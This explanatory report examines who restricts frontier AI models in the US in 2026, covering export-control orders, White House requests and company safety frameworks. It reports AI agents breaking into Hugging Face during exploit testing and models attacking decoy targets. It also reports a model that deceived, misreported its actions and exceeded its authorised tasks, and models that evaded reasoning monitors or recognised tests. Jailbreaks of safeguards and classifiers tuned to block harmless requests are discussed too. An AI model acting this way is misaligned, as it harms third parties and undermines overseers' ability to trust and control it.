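# US government pressure on AI companies to restrict their models, compared with industry self-governance

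## Who can restrict an AI model in the United States, and by what means

The companies that build the most capable AI systems in the United States withhold some of their systems' capabilities. A model that can find security flaws in software may refuse to do so for ordinary customers, or its maker may offer it only to a few organisations. An open dispute arose in June 2026 over whether companies or the federal government decide on these restrictions. That month, a Commerce Department order led Anthropic to take two models off the market, and the White House asked OpenAI to limit the launch of another.

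No federal statute requires a licence to build or sell an AI model, so most limits come from *self-governance*, in which companies write and apply their own limits, though no law requires them to, and can change them. Officials can still apply *government pressure*, which is any act meant to change what a company builds, releases or restricts, from a private request to a binding order.

### Models and safeguards

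A *frontier model* is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and its maker is a *frontier developer*. Because models keep improving, anyone who writes a rule has to choose how to measure which ones count. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the House of Representatives, uses computation. It covers only developers who train models with more than 10^26 operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros), according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). President Trump's Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026, published by the White House as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), uses ability instead. It directs the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) to decide which models count as "covered frontier models" based on a classified test of their cyber skills. A model trained with modest computation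 might still be good at hacking, and only a test of ability would catch it.

A *safeguard* is a measure that makes a model harder to misuse or less likely to act outside its instructions. For example, Anthropic began selling Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 as a version of its powerful Mythos class of models that it had "made safe for general use". Each prompt passes through *classifiers*, smaller AI systems that screen requests and answers and block those they classify as dangerous. According to *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, these classifiers flag requests about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry, building cutting-edge AI, and distillation (training one model on the outputs of another). Fable 5 then either refuses the request or passes it to Claude Opus 4.8, a weaker Anthropic model. The user receives a notice of the switch, as Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s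 Claude Fable 5 is out for public use* also reports.

A *jailbreak* is a way of prompting a model to get past its safeguards. Most jailbreaks are narrow and yield some forbidden information in specific circumstances, while a *universal* jailbreak unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviour. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, Anthropic wrote that testers had spent thousands of hours attacking the model's safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak. It expected someone to find one eventually, and doubted that any company could yet make a model immune to all jailbreaks. So it tried to keep jailbreaks narrow or difficult to produce, monitored use to catch the successful ones, and kept customer data for 30 days to study attacks. Anthropic was defending the model against a government order, so it had an interest in making the safeguards look strong.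 But if it is right that no safeguard is perfect, someone has to decide how much jailbreaking is tolerable.

Companies set out such judgements in a *safety framework*, a published policy that links levels of dangerous capability to the safeguards the company promises at each level. A *capability threshold* is the level at which a framework requires stronger safeguards. According to Tam, a lawyer at Baker McKenzie, a California law in effect since January 2026 requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks, which they still draft themselves, and to report critical incidents. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois will require yearly independent audits from 2028.

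### Where a limit can fall

Someone who wants to keep a dangerous capability from the public can restrict a model's training, its internal use, its public release, which customers can use it, or the answers it gives.

The earliest way to restrict a model is to limit training, which prevents the model from being created. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed such a limit in September 2026. Their bill would pause advanced AI development until Congress had set up a federal agency to oversee it, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Limits on internal use apply to the developer's own staff. In June, a Commerce Department order barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and the related Mythos 5. Fortune (2026) reported that the order included foreign nationals who worked for Anthropic inside the United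 States.

In at least one important case, an AI company itself decided when to release a model to the public. Anthropic at first judged that no existing safeguards were good enough for its Mythos model, so it gave access to only a handful of organisations. Less than three months later, it put a version on general sale, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). Dianne Na Penn, an Anthropic product executive, told Fortune (2026) that the company had become more confident in its guardrails.

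Company and government decisions mix most in the list of customers. *Restricted release* means giving a model only to chosen customers, or giving the public only a version with stronger safeguards. Anthropic did both in June. It released Fable 5 to the public, and it gave Mythos 5, with some of the safeguards lifted, to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers. Anthropic said that it would deploy Mythos 5 in collaboration with the US government. *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) reported that GPT-5.6 went first to customers whom the Trump administration had approved. Fable 5's classifiers act at the fifth point, the answers. A limit there removes only some of the model's uses and leaves it on sale.

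### Six forms of pressure, from weakest to strongest

A **private request** has no legal force. A company can refuse without breaking the law, but it has to consider how officials might respond. In June 2026 two White House offices, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy, asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a small set of government-approved partners. The request came about two weeks after the Commerce Department's order to Anthropic. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called it the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. A source told CNN, in a report carried by Hiru News, that OpenAI agreed to the limit as a path toward a public launch. OpenAI said at the time that it did not prefer to release models this way. *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here’s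 Why You Can’t Use Them*, published while the limits were in place, said that cooperation "doesn't seem all that voluntary". When the limits ended in July, a White House official disputed that the administration had given a "green light", correctly noting that OpenAI needed no permission, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

A company can also make a **public commitment** to restrict its models. The most prominent is the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six technology companies signed on 29 September 2026. It seems to carry no legal force, according to El Cronista's *What is Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence Force’?*. A Semafor report quoted on 4 December in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) still described it as "nonbinding", after officials and the companies had agreed on dates for carrying it out. A company that doesn't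 sign, or signs and falls short, risks its reputation and perhaps its standing with the president. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reported that the president's AI task force told companies in October to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". It is unclear what the task force could do to a company that ignored the warning.

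Under a **testing agreement**, a company lets a government body evaluate a model before its public release. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, announced agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024 and with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. It also renegotiated the two earlier agreements to fit the Trump administration's priorities, MeriTalk reported. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 assessments, some on versions that developers had supplied with weaker guardrails, according to SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews*. A developer that declines testing gives up the evaluators' findings and an early chance to resolve officials' concerns. But the government may still restrict a model whose developer cooperates. Anthropic worked with the US government to test Fable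 5's safeguards in the weeks before launch, and the Commerce Department issued its order three days after the launch.

A **contract condition** is a requirement the government sets as a buyer. In July 2025 the White House issued an executive order on unbiased AI in federal procurement (New Space Economy, 2026). Such an order makes the content of a model's answers part of the terms of sale. A vendor that refuses loses the business, and the loss is larger the more it sells to federal agencies. Contract conditions can also loosen restrictions, since an agency may want a model with fewer restrictions than the public version has.

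An **investigation** can force a company to disclose information. A congressional committee can issue a subpoena, a legal demand for documents or testimony, and a company that defies one risks contempt proceedings. More investigations are likely after the midterm elections of November 2026, in which Democrats won both chambers. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) lists AI companies' disclosure of safety incidents among the topics that Democrats and outside groups want to examine. Even a company that cooperates has to pay legal fees and take up executives' time, and its internal messages may become public. Investigators cannot withdraw a model themselves, but their findings can give another body grounds to act.

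Only a binding order makes it illegal for a company to refuse. The June 2026 order to Anthropic relied on export control, a legal power to require a licence before a technology reaches foreign countries or foreign nationals. Greenberg Traurig, a law firm, described it as the first known US use of export-control authority of this kind. Anthropic complied the same day but disputed the grounds. Disobeying an export-control order carries civil and criminal penalties.

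This ranking is by legal force, which does not closely match practical effect. The request to OpenAI and the order to Anthropic each temporarily kept a frontier model from the general public, though only Anthropic would have broken the law by refusing.

### What each federal body can and cannot compel

At the start of December 2026, Congress had still not passed a federal licensing statute. Tam's late-November review found several bipartisan bills with mandatory requirements, none of which had become law. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2 December 2026) described states moving ahead without comprehensive federal legislation. Federal bodies therefore rely on persuasion or on powers that Congress granted for other purposes.

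The **White House offices**, including that of the National Cyber Director, can advise, coordinate and make requests. The president can direct federal agencies by executive order, but he needs authority from the Constitution or a statute to bind a private company. In his order of 2 June, Trump told agencies to design a voluntary framework under which developers could ask whether a model counts as covered, give the government access for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, and help choose those partners. Under section 3(c) of the order, nothing in that section can be read as authorizing mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits. But the order left intact every authority that departments already hold by law, and ten days later the Commerce Department used one of them against Anthropic.

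In October, Trump added another White House body, the Super Intelligence Force, under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. It has 120 days to report to the president. Its charter, as reported in Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*, proposes examining whether the law should require AI laboratories to notify the government of security breaches and attempts to bypass safeguards. The White House has announced no enforcement powers for the group, but its vice chairs include the head of the Federal Trade Commission and a senior Pentagon official, who have real powers in their own posts.

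The **Commerce Department** has both one of the mildest means of restricting AI models and the strongest one used so far. The mild one is CAISI, which began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute under President Biden. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced its present mandate and the CAISI name in June 2025, according to MeriTalk's *Commerce Dept. Ditches ‘Safety’ in AISI Rebrand*. Its name changed again after Trump told agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists its tools as voluntary agreements, voluntary standards and unclassified evaluations. The center cannot demand a model or stop a release. The strongest means is export control, which covers foreign access but can stop a release in practice. Anthropic's American customers lost Fable 5 because the company switched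 it off for everyone to be sure of complying.

The **Pentagon**, which the administration calls the Department of War, influences AI companies mainly as a customer. Its AI office, called the Super Intelligence Office since 13 November 2026, offers companies routes to military contracts, according to The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon Renames CDAO the Super Intelligence Office*. Purchase terms bind the vendor in that sale but do not by themselves govern what it offers anyone else. The NSA, part of the department, can classify a model as "covered" under the June order, but the developer's cooperation after that is voluntary.

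The **Federal Trade Commission** (FTC) enforces a general ban on unfair or deceptive business practices. It can demand documents and take a company to court, for instance over a false claim about a product's safety, but it has no power to approve a model before launch. In July it voted to seek comment on a proposed statement that federal law overrides state AI laws where the two conflict, which is known as *preemption*. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group, answered that the commission has no such authority, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

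**Congress** alone could create a federal licence for AI models. It could also give an agency a narrower power. The FRONTIER Act, for example, would let the Commerce Secretary suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Until a bill passes both chambers and survives a possible veto, Congress can compel only testimony and documents.

### Whether companies decide alone, and whether they should

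Arguments about who restricts AI models often confuse the claim that companies alone set the limits on their models with the claim that they should. Evidence about who imposed each restriction can show whether the first claim is true. The second is a value judgement. Evidence can inform it, for example by showing how well companies kept their promises, but cannot settle who ought to hold the power.

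People can accept either claim and reject the other. Anthropic chose Fable 5's safeguards, but in its protest against the June order it wrote that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a transparent and fair statutory process. El Cronista reports that Trump has presented the Accord as the industry regulating itself and has ruled out federal AI regulation. Yet his officials had approved the first customers for an OpenAI model three months before the signing. The descriptive claim also depends heavily on the word "alone", since a company may write a safeguard because officials asked for it or to avoid something worse.

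People disagree about who restricts AI models in the United States and who should. One view is that AI companies set the limits themselves, because they write the safety frameworks, build the safeguards and need nobody's permission to release a model. A second is that the federal government now decides what is released, since officials showed in June 2026 that they could force a model off the market or choose who received it first. A third, based on the longer record, is that the government has mostly opposed restrictions, by removing federal rules and fighting state ones. A fourth is that limits should be based on a statute, so that what the public can use doesn't depend on a company's change of mind or an official's private request.

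## The view that AI companies set the limits themselves

People who believe that companies set the limits on dangerous capabilities include both defenders and critics of the arrangement.

Defenders argue that the companies know their models best and can act fastest. OpenAI's testing of GPT-6 Astra, the flagship model it released in September 2026, supports the point about expertise. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document published with the model, reports that the company's testers searched for jailbreaks with access to Astra's private reasoning and the internal policies behind its safeguards, neither of which ordinary users can see. One part of that search took the equivalent of about 200,000 hours on a single A100 chip. Astra also illustrates how fast a company can act. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026),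 the company concluded on the night of 6 August that it could not rule out the highest level of hacking ability in the model. The next day it published that conclusion and paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules. To do the same, a government agency would have needed access to the unreleased model and its own evaluators.

Critics agree that the companies set the limits, and object to it. Nobody elected the people who set the thresholds at OpenAI or Anthropic, and the public cannot remove them if they judge badly. James Uthmeier, Florida's Republican attorney general, asked a court to stop OpenAI from developing new products without safety standards approved by a third party, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI cancels its advanced model launch, then heads to lunch with Trump* (2026). In *OpenAI Pulls New AI Model Over Safety Concerns, but There's a Catch* (2026),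 the conservative outlet RedState praised OpenAI for cancelling a model that its own safety team would not clear, but asked what happens when a company judges wrongly or has lower standards. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic itself called it alarming that the world seemed on track to develop superhuman systems without stronger mechanisms to ensure safety across the industry.

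### How a safety framework works

Under a safety framework, a company defines a threshold, tests its model against it, applies the safeguards the threshold calls for, and decides whether to release the model. OpenAI first published its version, the Preparedness Framework, in December 2023. In 2026, its models reached the framework's High and Critical levels for cybersecurity.

Both levels concern *zero-days*, software flaws that the software's makers do not yet know about, and *exploits*, working methods of attacking through a flaw. OpenAI rates a model High if it can develop zero-day exploits that work remotely against well-defended systems, or meaningfully help with complex, stealthy intrusions into companies or industrial sites. It rates a model Critical if the model can find and exploit zero-days of every severity in many hardened, real-world critical systems without human intervention,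 or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only the goal. Unlike a Critical model, which can do most of the attacker's work, a High model may still depend on a skilled attacker.

OpenAI first treated a model as High in February 2026, when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. It gave the same rating to GPT-5.6 Sol, which Astra later replaced as OpenAI's top model.

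OpenAI first tested Astra with automated benchmarks. In ExploitBench, a model has to turn 41 known flaws in V8, the JavaScript engine of the Chrome browser, into working attacks. Astra scored 100%, but OpenAI suspected that it had seen some of the flaws in training. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the assigned flaw and instead used a different one that it recalled from 2024. So OpenAI built another test from 20 flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended. Astra still did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it found and used two zero-days during the test.

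OpenAI's security experts then gave Astra a goal, source code and common research tools, and let it work without advice. After 29 hours it broke out of the protections of a widely used browser. The experts realised that this copy lacked some of the public version's defences, and Astra needed another 12 hours to defeat the public version. It also took full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user account within 12 hours. Irregular, an outside security lab, reported more modest results. Astra solved 86 of the lab's 226 challenges on real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target.

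OpenAI therefore had to compare mixed evidence with its own wording. In *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, it concluded that Astra was Critical. This was the more cautious reading, since someone could argue that a browser, an operating system and a few other targets are not "many" critical systems. The conclusion committed OpenAI to stronger safeguards during development and before release.

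Those safeguards had to guard against malicious people using Astra to attack others and against Astra taking harmful actions that nobody had authorised. A model can act without authorisation inside the company too, so limiting public release would not be enough. OpenAI trained Astra to refuse dangerous cyber requests, used classifiers that can halt an answer partway through, and added monitors that read the model's reasoning and can pause a task. When testers tried to get past the refusals with jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% of cyber requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. The comparison probably overstates Astra's advantage, because OpenAI had designed the prompts to defeat its earlier models.

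A company also has to choose how many harmless requests it is willing to block. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company sets its cyber classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, so that a jailbreak that gets slightly past the classifiers reaches only this "safety margin" and not dangerous requests. Anthropic made the margin for Fable 5 much larger than in any earlier launch, knowing that it would frustrate users. It has also begun drafting a shared scale for the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. If governments adopt the scale, they will judge companies by a measure that the companies wrote. It would score how much capability a jailbreak unlocks, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to turn into an attack, and how easy it is to find.

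Under self-governance, the company decides whether to release a model. For Astra, OpenAI prepared an internal report on the safeguards, its Safety Advisory Group made a recommendation, and its leadership decided that the safeguards were sufficient for a public launch despite a known weakness. OpenAI disclosed in its *Safety overview* (2026) that Astra had more control over its written reasoning than GPT-5.6 Sol and could sometimes evade the monitors when testers told it to. OpenAI had also found that Astra was less likely than its predecessor to break safety restrictions. A more cautious company, or a government official, might still have waited.

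Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use known weapons that could cause catastrophic damage. It reaches CB-2 if it can significantly help more capable groups, such as expert-backed teams with moderate resources, to create new weapons that could cause far more damage than COVID-19.

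Applying these definitions takes a lot of judgement, as Anthropic's assessment of Mythos Preview in April 2026 shows. The company found it hard to be confident whether the model had reached CB-1, so it applied the classifiers and access controls for that threshold. To assess CB-2, it asked experts to compare the model's help with that of specialists, and it had biology PhD graduates use the model to plan a catastrophic scenario. None produced a plan without critical shortcomings, and Anthropic concluded that the model had not reached CB-2. But it conceded that under a "very literal reading" of its policy, Mythos Preview and many other models already gave such teams significant help by making them more productive. It judged the model by the threshold's intended meaning instead, and said it would probably revise the text.

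Anthropic's narrow reading of its own rule is sensible, since almost any useful tool makes a team more productive. But OpenAI read its own rule broadly, and nobody outside either company had the authority to overrule them.

### Mythos Preview and its chosen users

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced that it would not make Mythos Preview generally available. The model could find and exploit zero-days in major operating systems and browsers on its own, and Anthropic feared that attackers would benefit as well as defenders. In February, the company had also held a 24-hour review of the model's behaviour before letting staff use an early version widely, the first time it had held such a review.

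Anthropic gave the model to selected defenders instead. *Project Glasswing* names 11 outside launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also received access. The terms restricted them to cybersecurity work, and Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits. When it expanded the programme, Anthropic estimated that a major attack on most of the partners could affect more than 100 million people.

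Anthropic wrote in a footnote that its decision did not stem from its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, which it had rewritten in February. Under that policy, it had judged that catastrophic risks remained low. The footnote supports the view that companies limit themselves, because Anthropic went further than its published rules required. But critics can argue that because no rule required the restriction, Anthropic could lift it without breaking a promise.

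There is little sign that officials asked for the restriction. Government organisations were among the outside groups that tested Mythos Preview, and Anthropic used the results in its risk assessment, but it described the decision to withhold the model as its own. The timing is consistent with that account. Anthropic wrote on 30 June that it had worked closely with the White House, the Treasury and the Commerce Department for ten weeks as they developed the approach in Trump's June executive order, so that work would have begun about two weeks after the announcement. But Anthropic had collaborated with government testers for nearly two years, so officials may have known about the model's abilities before the public did.

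### The Hugging Face break-in and OpenAI's pauses

In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. An *agent* is a model that carries out a long task with tools, such as a program that runs code. The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test in which a model must turn known software flaws into working attacks on an assigned target. Fortune (2026) reported that GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model that OpenAI has since deactivated took part in the break-in.

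OpenAI responded by restricting its own research, and described the measures on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Immediately after the incident, it stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. For two weeks, it also paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, on the latest models it intended to release. Its largest planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August, and on 1 September OpenAI was still holding back some smaller experimental runs.

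As part of its new safeguards, OpenAI began monitoring all reinforcement learning and all evaluations that involve tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. It had previously concentrated on the work it considered riskiest. It estimates that the monitoring takes computing power equal to about 20% of what the monitored models use. When the system raises its most serious alert, staff have 30 minutes to establish that it is false, and otherwise they should pause the activity. OpenAI also believes that the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the break-in, which would mean that its own use of the models was less well protected than its customers' use.

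OpenAI gave two reasons for slowing down: the break-in and the early evidence that Astra might be Critical. It mentioned no request from officials. This is weak evidence that there was none, since a company may prefer to look independent. But Anthropic's position suggests that the government made no general demand. Days before OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic had insisted that its safety measures were solid enough that it did not need to slow down, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Officials could have pressed OpenAI alone, because its agents had caused the incident, but neither OpenAI nor Axios reported that they did. Axios instead pointed to a commercial consideration. Both companies were preparing to go public, and a difference in safety policy could put them on different release schedules.

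### Astra's staged release

OpenAI disclosed Astra's hacking ability almost four weeks before it released the model. Its August slowdown may have been the first public example of a frontier developer slowing a model specifically because of cyber concerns, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026). Anthropic had withheld Mythos Preview for similar reasons in April, but it had already finished that model.

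During the delay, OpenAI checked whether Astra would repeat what the agents had done to Hugging Face. It added decoy targets to the hardest ExploitGym tasks, so that a model could attack the decoys instead of solving the task. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without the safeguards in OpenAI's products, attacked the decoys in 56% of tests, while Astra attacked them in none. That is a large improvement, but Astra may behave differently when it recognises a test. In a separate simulation of ordinary coding work, its reasoning showed signs that it recognised a test in about 9% of tasks. OpenAI revised the system card on 9 September to add that an absence of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable elsewhere.

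OpenAI released Astra on 3 September to a limited set of organisations in its Daybreak programme. Paying ChatGPT customers and outside developers were to get it within days, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). The most advanced cyber functions went only to a small group of testers. OpenAI planned to widen access to them later through Daybreak Blue, a version for vetted defenders.

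The standard version is much less useful for hacking. In OpenAI's tests, it completed 2.4% of requests to write proof-of-concept exploits, which demonstrate that a flaw is real, while Daybreak Blue completed 92%. For simulated attacks of the kind that security teams run on systems they are authorised to test, the figures were 7.4% and 76.9%. OpenAI warned that its monitors might also slow or stop ordinary customers' legitimate tasks, including some with no direct connection to cybersecurity.

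Officials may have had a larger part in this restriction than in any other that companies announced as their own in 2026. OpenAI had promised in August to test Astra's capabilities with relevant government agencies. The staged launch also resembled the one the White House had requested for GPT-5.6 in June. In late September, Stan (2026) reported in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* that the White House had also asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with Britain's government testers until the United States had tested them. A senior official told Politico that this had been "our policy with every new frontier model".

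Even if the official was right and the government expected to examine Astra early, officials may not have chosen the restrictions. OpenAI tied Astra's limits to a threshold it had written itself and credited much of the outside testing to private groups, including Irregular, the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio and four firms that searched for jailbreaks.

### The cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra

On Monday 28 September, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). The company had planned to launch it in October and was expected to build it into ChatGPT and its coding product, Codex.

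OpenAI shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because of the model's behaviour. In internal tests, it was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes misreported what it had done, according to *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026). It also tended to go beyond its authorised task without checking back. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model fell short in both respects. According to Mother Jones, she also described a trade-off between a model that gets on with its work and one that takes shortcuts, which people in the industry call "laziness".

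OpenAI cancelled GPT-6 Astra's successor because of these faults in how the model used its abilities, not because it reached a cybersecurity threshold. Astra had already reached the Critical level, and OpenAI kept selling it with stronger safeguards. OpenAI's staff were in the best position to observe how the successor used its abilities. The company made the decision a day before its annual developer conference, where it has often presented new products.

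The press accounts attribute the cancellation to OpenAI's internal tests and mention no request from officials. OpenAI was under pressure from several sources, however. On the same Monday, it apologised for hacking Australian government websites in June and said it would continue training only after it had improved its safeguards. Florida was pursuing its lawsuit, and technology executives, including OpenAI's president, were due to have lunch with Trump the next day. These events gave the company reasons to look responsible. But Trump had resisted calls to slow American AI development, on the grounds that China would benefit, so cancelling a flagship model was unlikely to please him.

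### Whether companies were anticipating an order

A company that expects a government order has a good reason to restrict its models first, because it keeps control over the details and may persuade officials that they do not need to act. A limit can therefore result from government pressure even if no official asked for it, and the company's announcement is unlikely to mention that pressure. Companies could reasonably expect further orders after the June order and the GPT-5.6 request, and all of the OpenAI restrictions described above came later.

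Anthropic's response to the June order shows how readily a company may adjust. It trained a new classifier while working closely with the government. It also offered officials earlier access to important models and offered its own staff to work alongside government testers. Once a company has made such offers, outsiders can no longer easily tell whether it is acting on its own judgement or on its guess about what officials want.

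Defenders of the companies can reply that several limits went beyond anything officials are known to have requested. Mythos Preview is good evidence for this, because Anthropic withheld it two months before the June order, when it had no precedent to fear. Anthropic might still have expected some reaction to a model that could break into major operating systems. The training pauses also support the reply, because OpenAI stopped research that no customer would have seen and delayed its largest training run, while the White House's June request to the company concerned which customers would receive a finished model.

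The clearest case of a company setting its own limits is OpenAI's decision to cancel GPT-6.1 Astra because it was less honest and less likely to stay within its instructions. The June order, by contrast, restricted foreign access after a report that researchers had got past Fable 5's cyber safeguards. If OpenAI had only wanted to avoid another such order, it could have released Astra with tighter cyber safeguards.

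The limits on Astra's cyber functions are more ambiguous evidence. They address the danger that concerned officials in June and use a similar method, early access for chosen customers. A company that feared an order would have done roughly what OpenAI did, and so would a company following its own framework. OpenAI wrote the framework in 2023, so it is less likely to have invented the Critical threshold to satisfy the Trump administration. That date does not explain why the company applied the threshold so cautiously in 2026.

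OpenAI also had to consider people other than federal officials, including those behind the Florida lawsuit, future investors and the organisations that its agents had hacked. These pressures might lead a company to restrict a model even if it expected no federal action. The company would still be choosing its own limits, though less freely than the word "voluntary" suggests.

Control over a limit can also shift after a company creates it. In April, Anthropic itself chose the first users of Mythos Preview. By the end of June, it had restored access to the successor model, Mythos 5, for a set of American organisations, but only after the government approved. It was also coordinating with officials over access for the remaining partners. In September, it offered Mythos 5.1 only to organisations in the United States, and Stan reported that it was still working with the government to let others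 in.

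## The view that Washington now decides what is released

On 17 July 2026, CNBC reported that the Trump administration was dictating which organisations could use the newest models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Constantin (2026) wrote in *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* that the partner lists of Anthropic's Project Glasswing and OpenAI's Daybreak programme now needed government approval. The White House described participation as voluntary, but CNBC's two anonymous sources disagreed.

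People who think the government now decides what is released argue that a company can no longer put a top model on sale, or pick its first users, unless officials agree. They accept that companies still write the safeguards and run most of the tests. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) described the Commerce Department's dealings with Anthropic as the start of a new regulatory regime. The evidence for this view is mainly the June order on Anthropic's models, the request that OpenAI limit GPT-5.6, and a September request about British testers.

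### Amazon's report and the ultimatum

Officials and Anthropic had disagreed for weeks over who could use Mythos. According to Herrera and Nolan's *The week that changed AI* (2026), Anthropic had given the government a list of 111 trusted organisations to receive the model, many of them overseas, and the administration approved the list. Anthropic later told officials that it had added about 50 more. The Washington Post reported that these included a South Korean telecommunications firm that officials suspected of ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said that Anthropic had quickly cut off a global telecommunications company when the government asked. Some accounts named SK Telecom, which denied any link with China.

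So officials were approving at least one list of users before June, earlier than the CNBC report implies. The Post reported that the National Security Agency wanted to go further and was pushing for emergency export controls even before Anthropic launched Fable 5.

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, on Tuesday 9 June. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites a source close to Anthropic who said the company had told the government about the launch several times and heard no objection. Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports a stronger claim, also from a person close to Anthropic, that the company had received the government's approval.

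Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, then tested Fable 5 and found a way around its safeguards. The jailbreak got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Amazon notified Anthropic. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding on a call he had scheduled with White House officials for another purpose. They encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who was leading the response to Mythos because it could threaten the financial system. According to Herrera and Nolan, Jassy told Bessent about the jailbreak but also said he was worried about the hacking abilities of every frontier model, not just Anthropic's.

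At least five more companies called senior officials that evening and the next morning, Axios reported. The government acted on complaints from industry, and the most important one came from a company with a large financial stake in Anthropic's success. It is unclear whether Jassy expected export controls to follow.

The accounts of Friday 12 June differ. An official told Axios that the administration had spent hours early that day trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw its latest model. A source at Anthropic said that officials gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down in a 1pm call, citing a national security threat without giving details. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, wrote that the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused, according to Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon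 led the White House to shut down* (2026).

These accounts are compatible. Anthropic thought the finding trivial, so it may well have refused to pull a product over it, and officials may have explained very little. In both accounts, officials asked first and issued an order when the company did not comply.

The order arrived at 5:21pm Eastern Time in a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Anthropic complied within five hours. A script run by the software developer Willison (2026) had been sending Fable 5 a short greeting about once a minute, and at 9:59pm it received an error message instead of a reply.

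### Why a bar on foreign nationals shut the models off for everyone

Lutnick ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before providing either model to any destination worldwide or to any "foreign person", wherever they were. News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), which carried Bloomberg's account of the letter, reported that he threatened criminal and civil penalties. American citizens could lawfully have continued to use Fable 5. But the order took effect at once, and Anthropic could not reliably check in real time which users were American, so it could comply only by switching the models off for every user.

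The order reached people inside the United States through the *deemed export* rule, which treats releasing controlled technology to a foreign national on American soil as an export to that person's home country. For example, if an Indian engineer on a temporary visa opens a controlled file in a San Francisco office, the company has legally exported it to India. Citizens and lawful permanent residents do not count as foreign persons, but many of Anthropic's researchers did. Rozenshtein (2026) pointed out in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that such a control might exclude some of the people the company needed to fix the problem.

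The rule also created difficulties for Anthropic's business customers. If a company had built Fable 5 into a coding tool or a sales platform, each foreign employee who used it could be receiving an export. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, advised companies to look for such hidden connections, including software that switched automatically to Anthropic's latest model.

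Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, acknowledged that the complete shutdown may also have served a political purpose, because angry American customers would put more pressure on the Commerce Department than foreign ones. But Anthropic already had a sufficient reason for the shutdown, since any sale to the wrong person risked prosecution.

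### The export-control power and the lawyers' doubts

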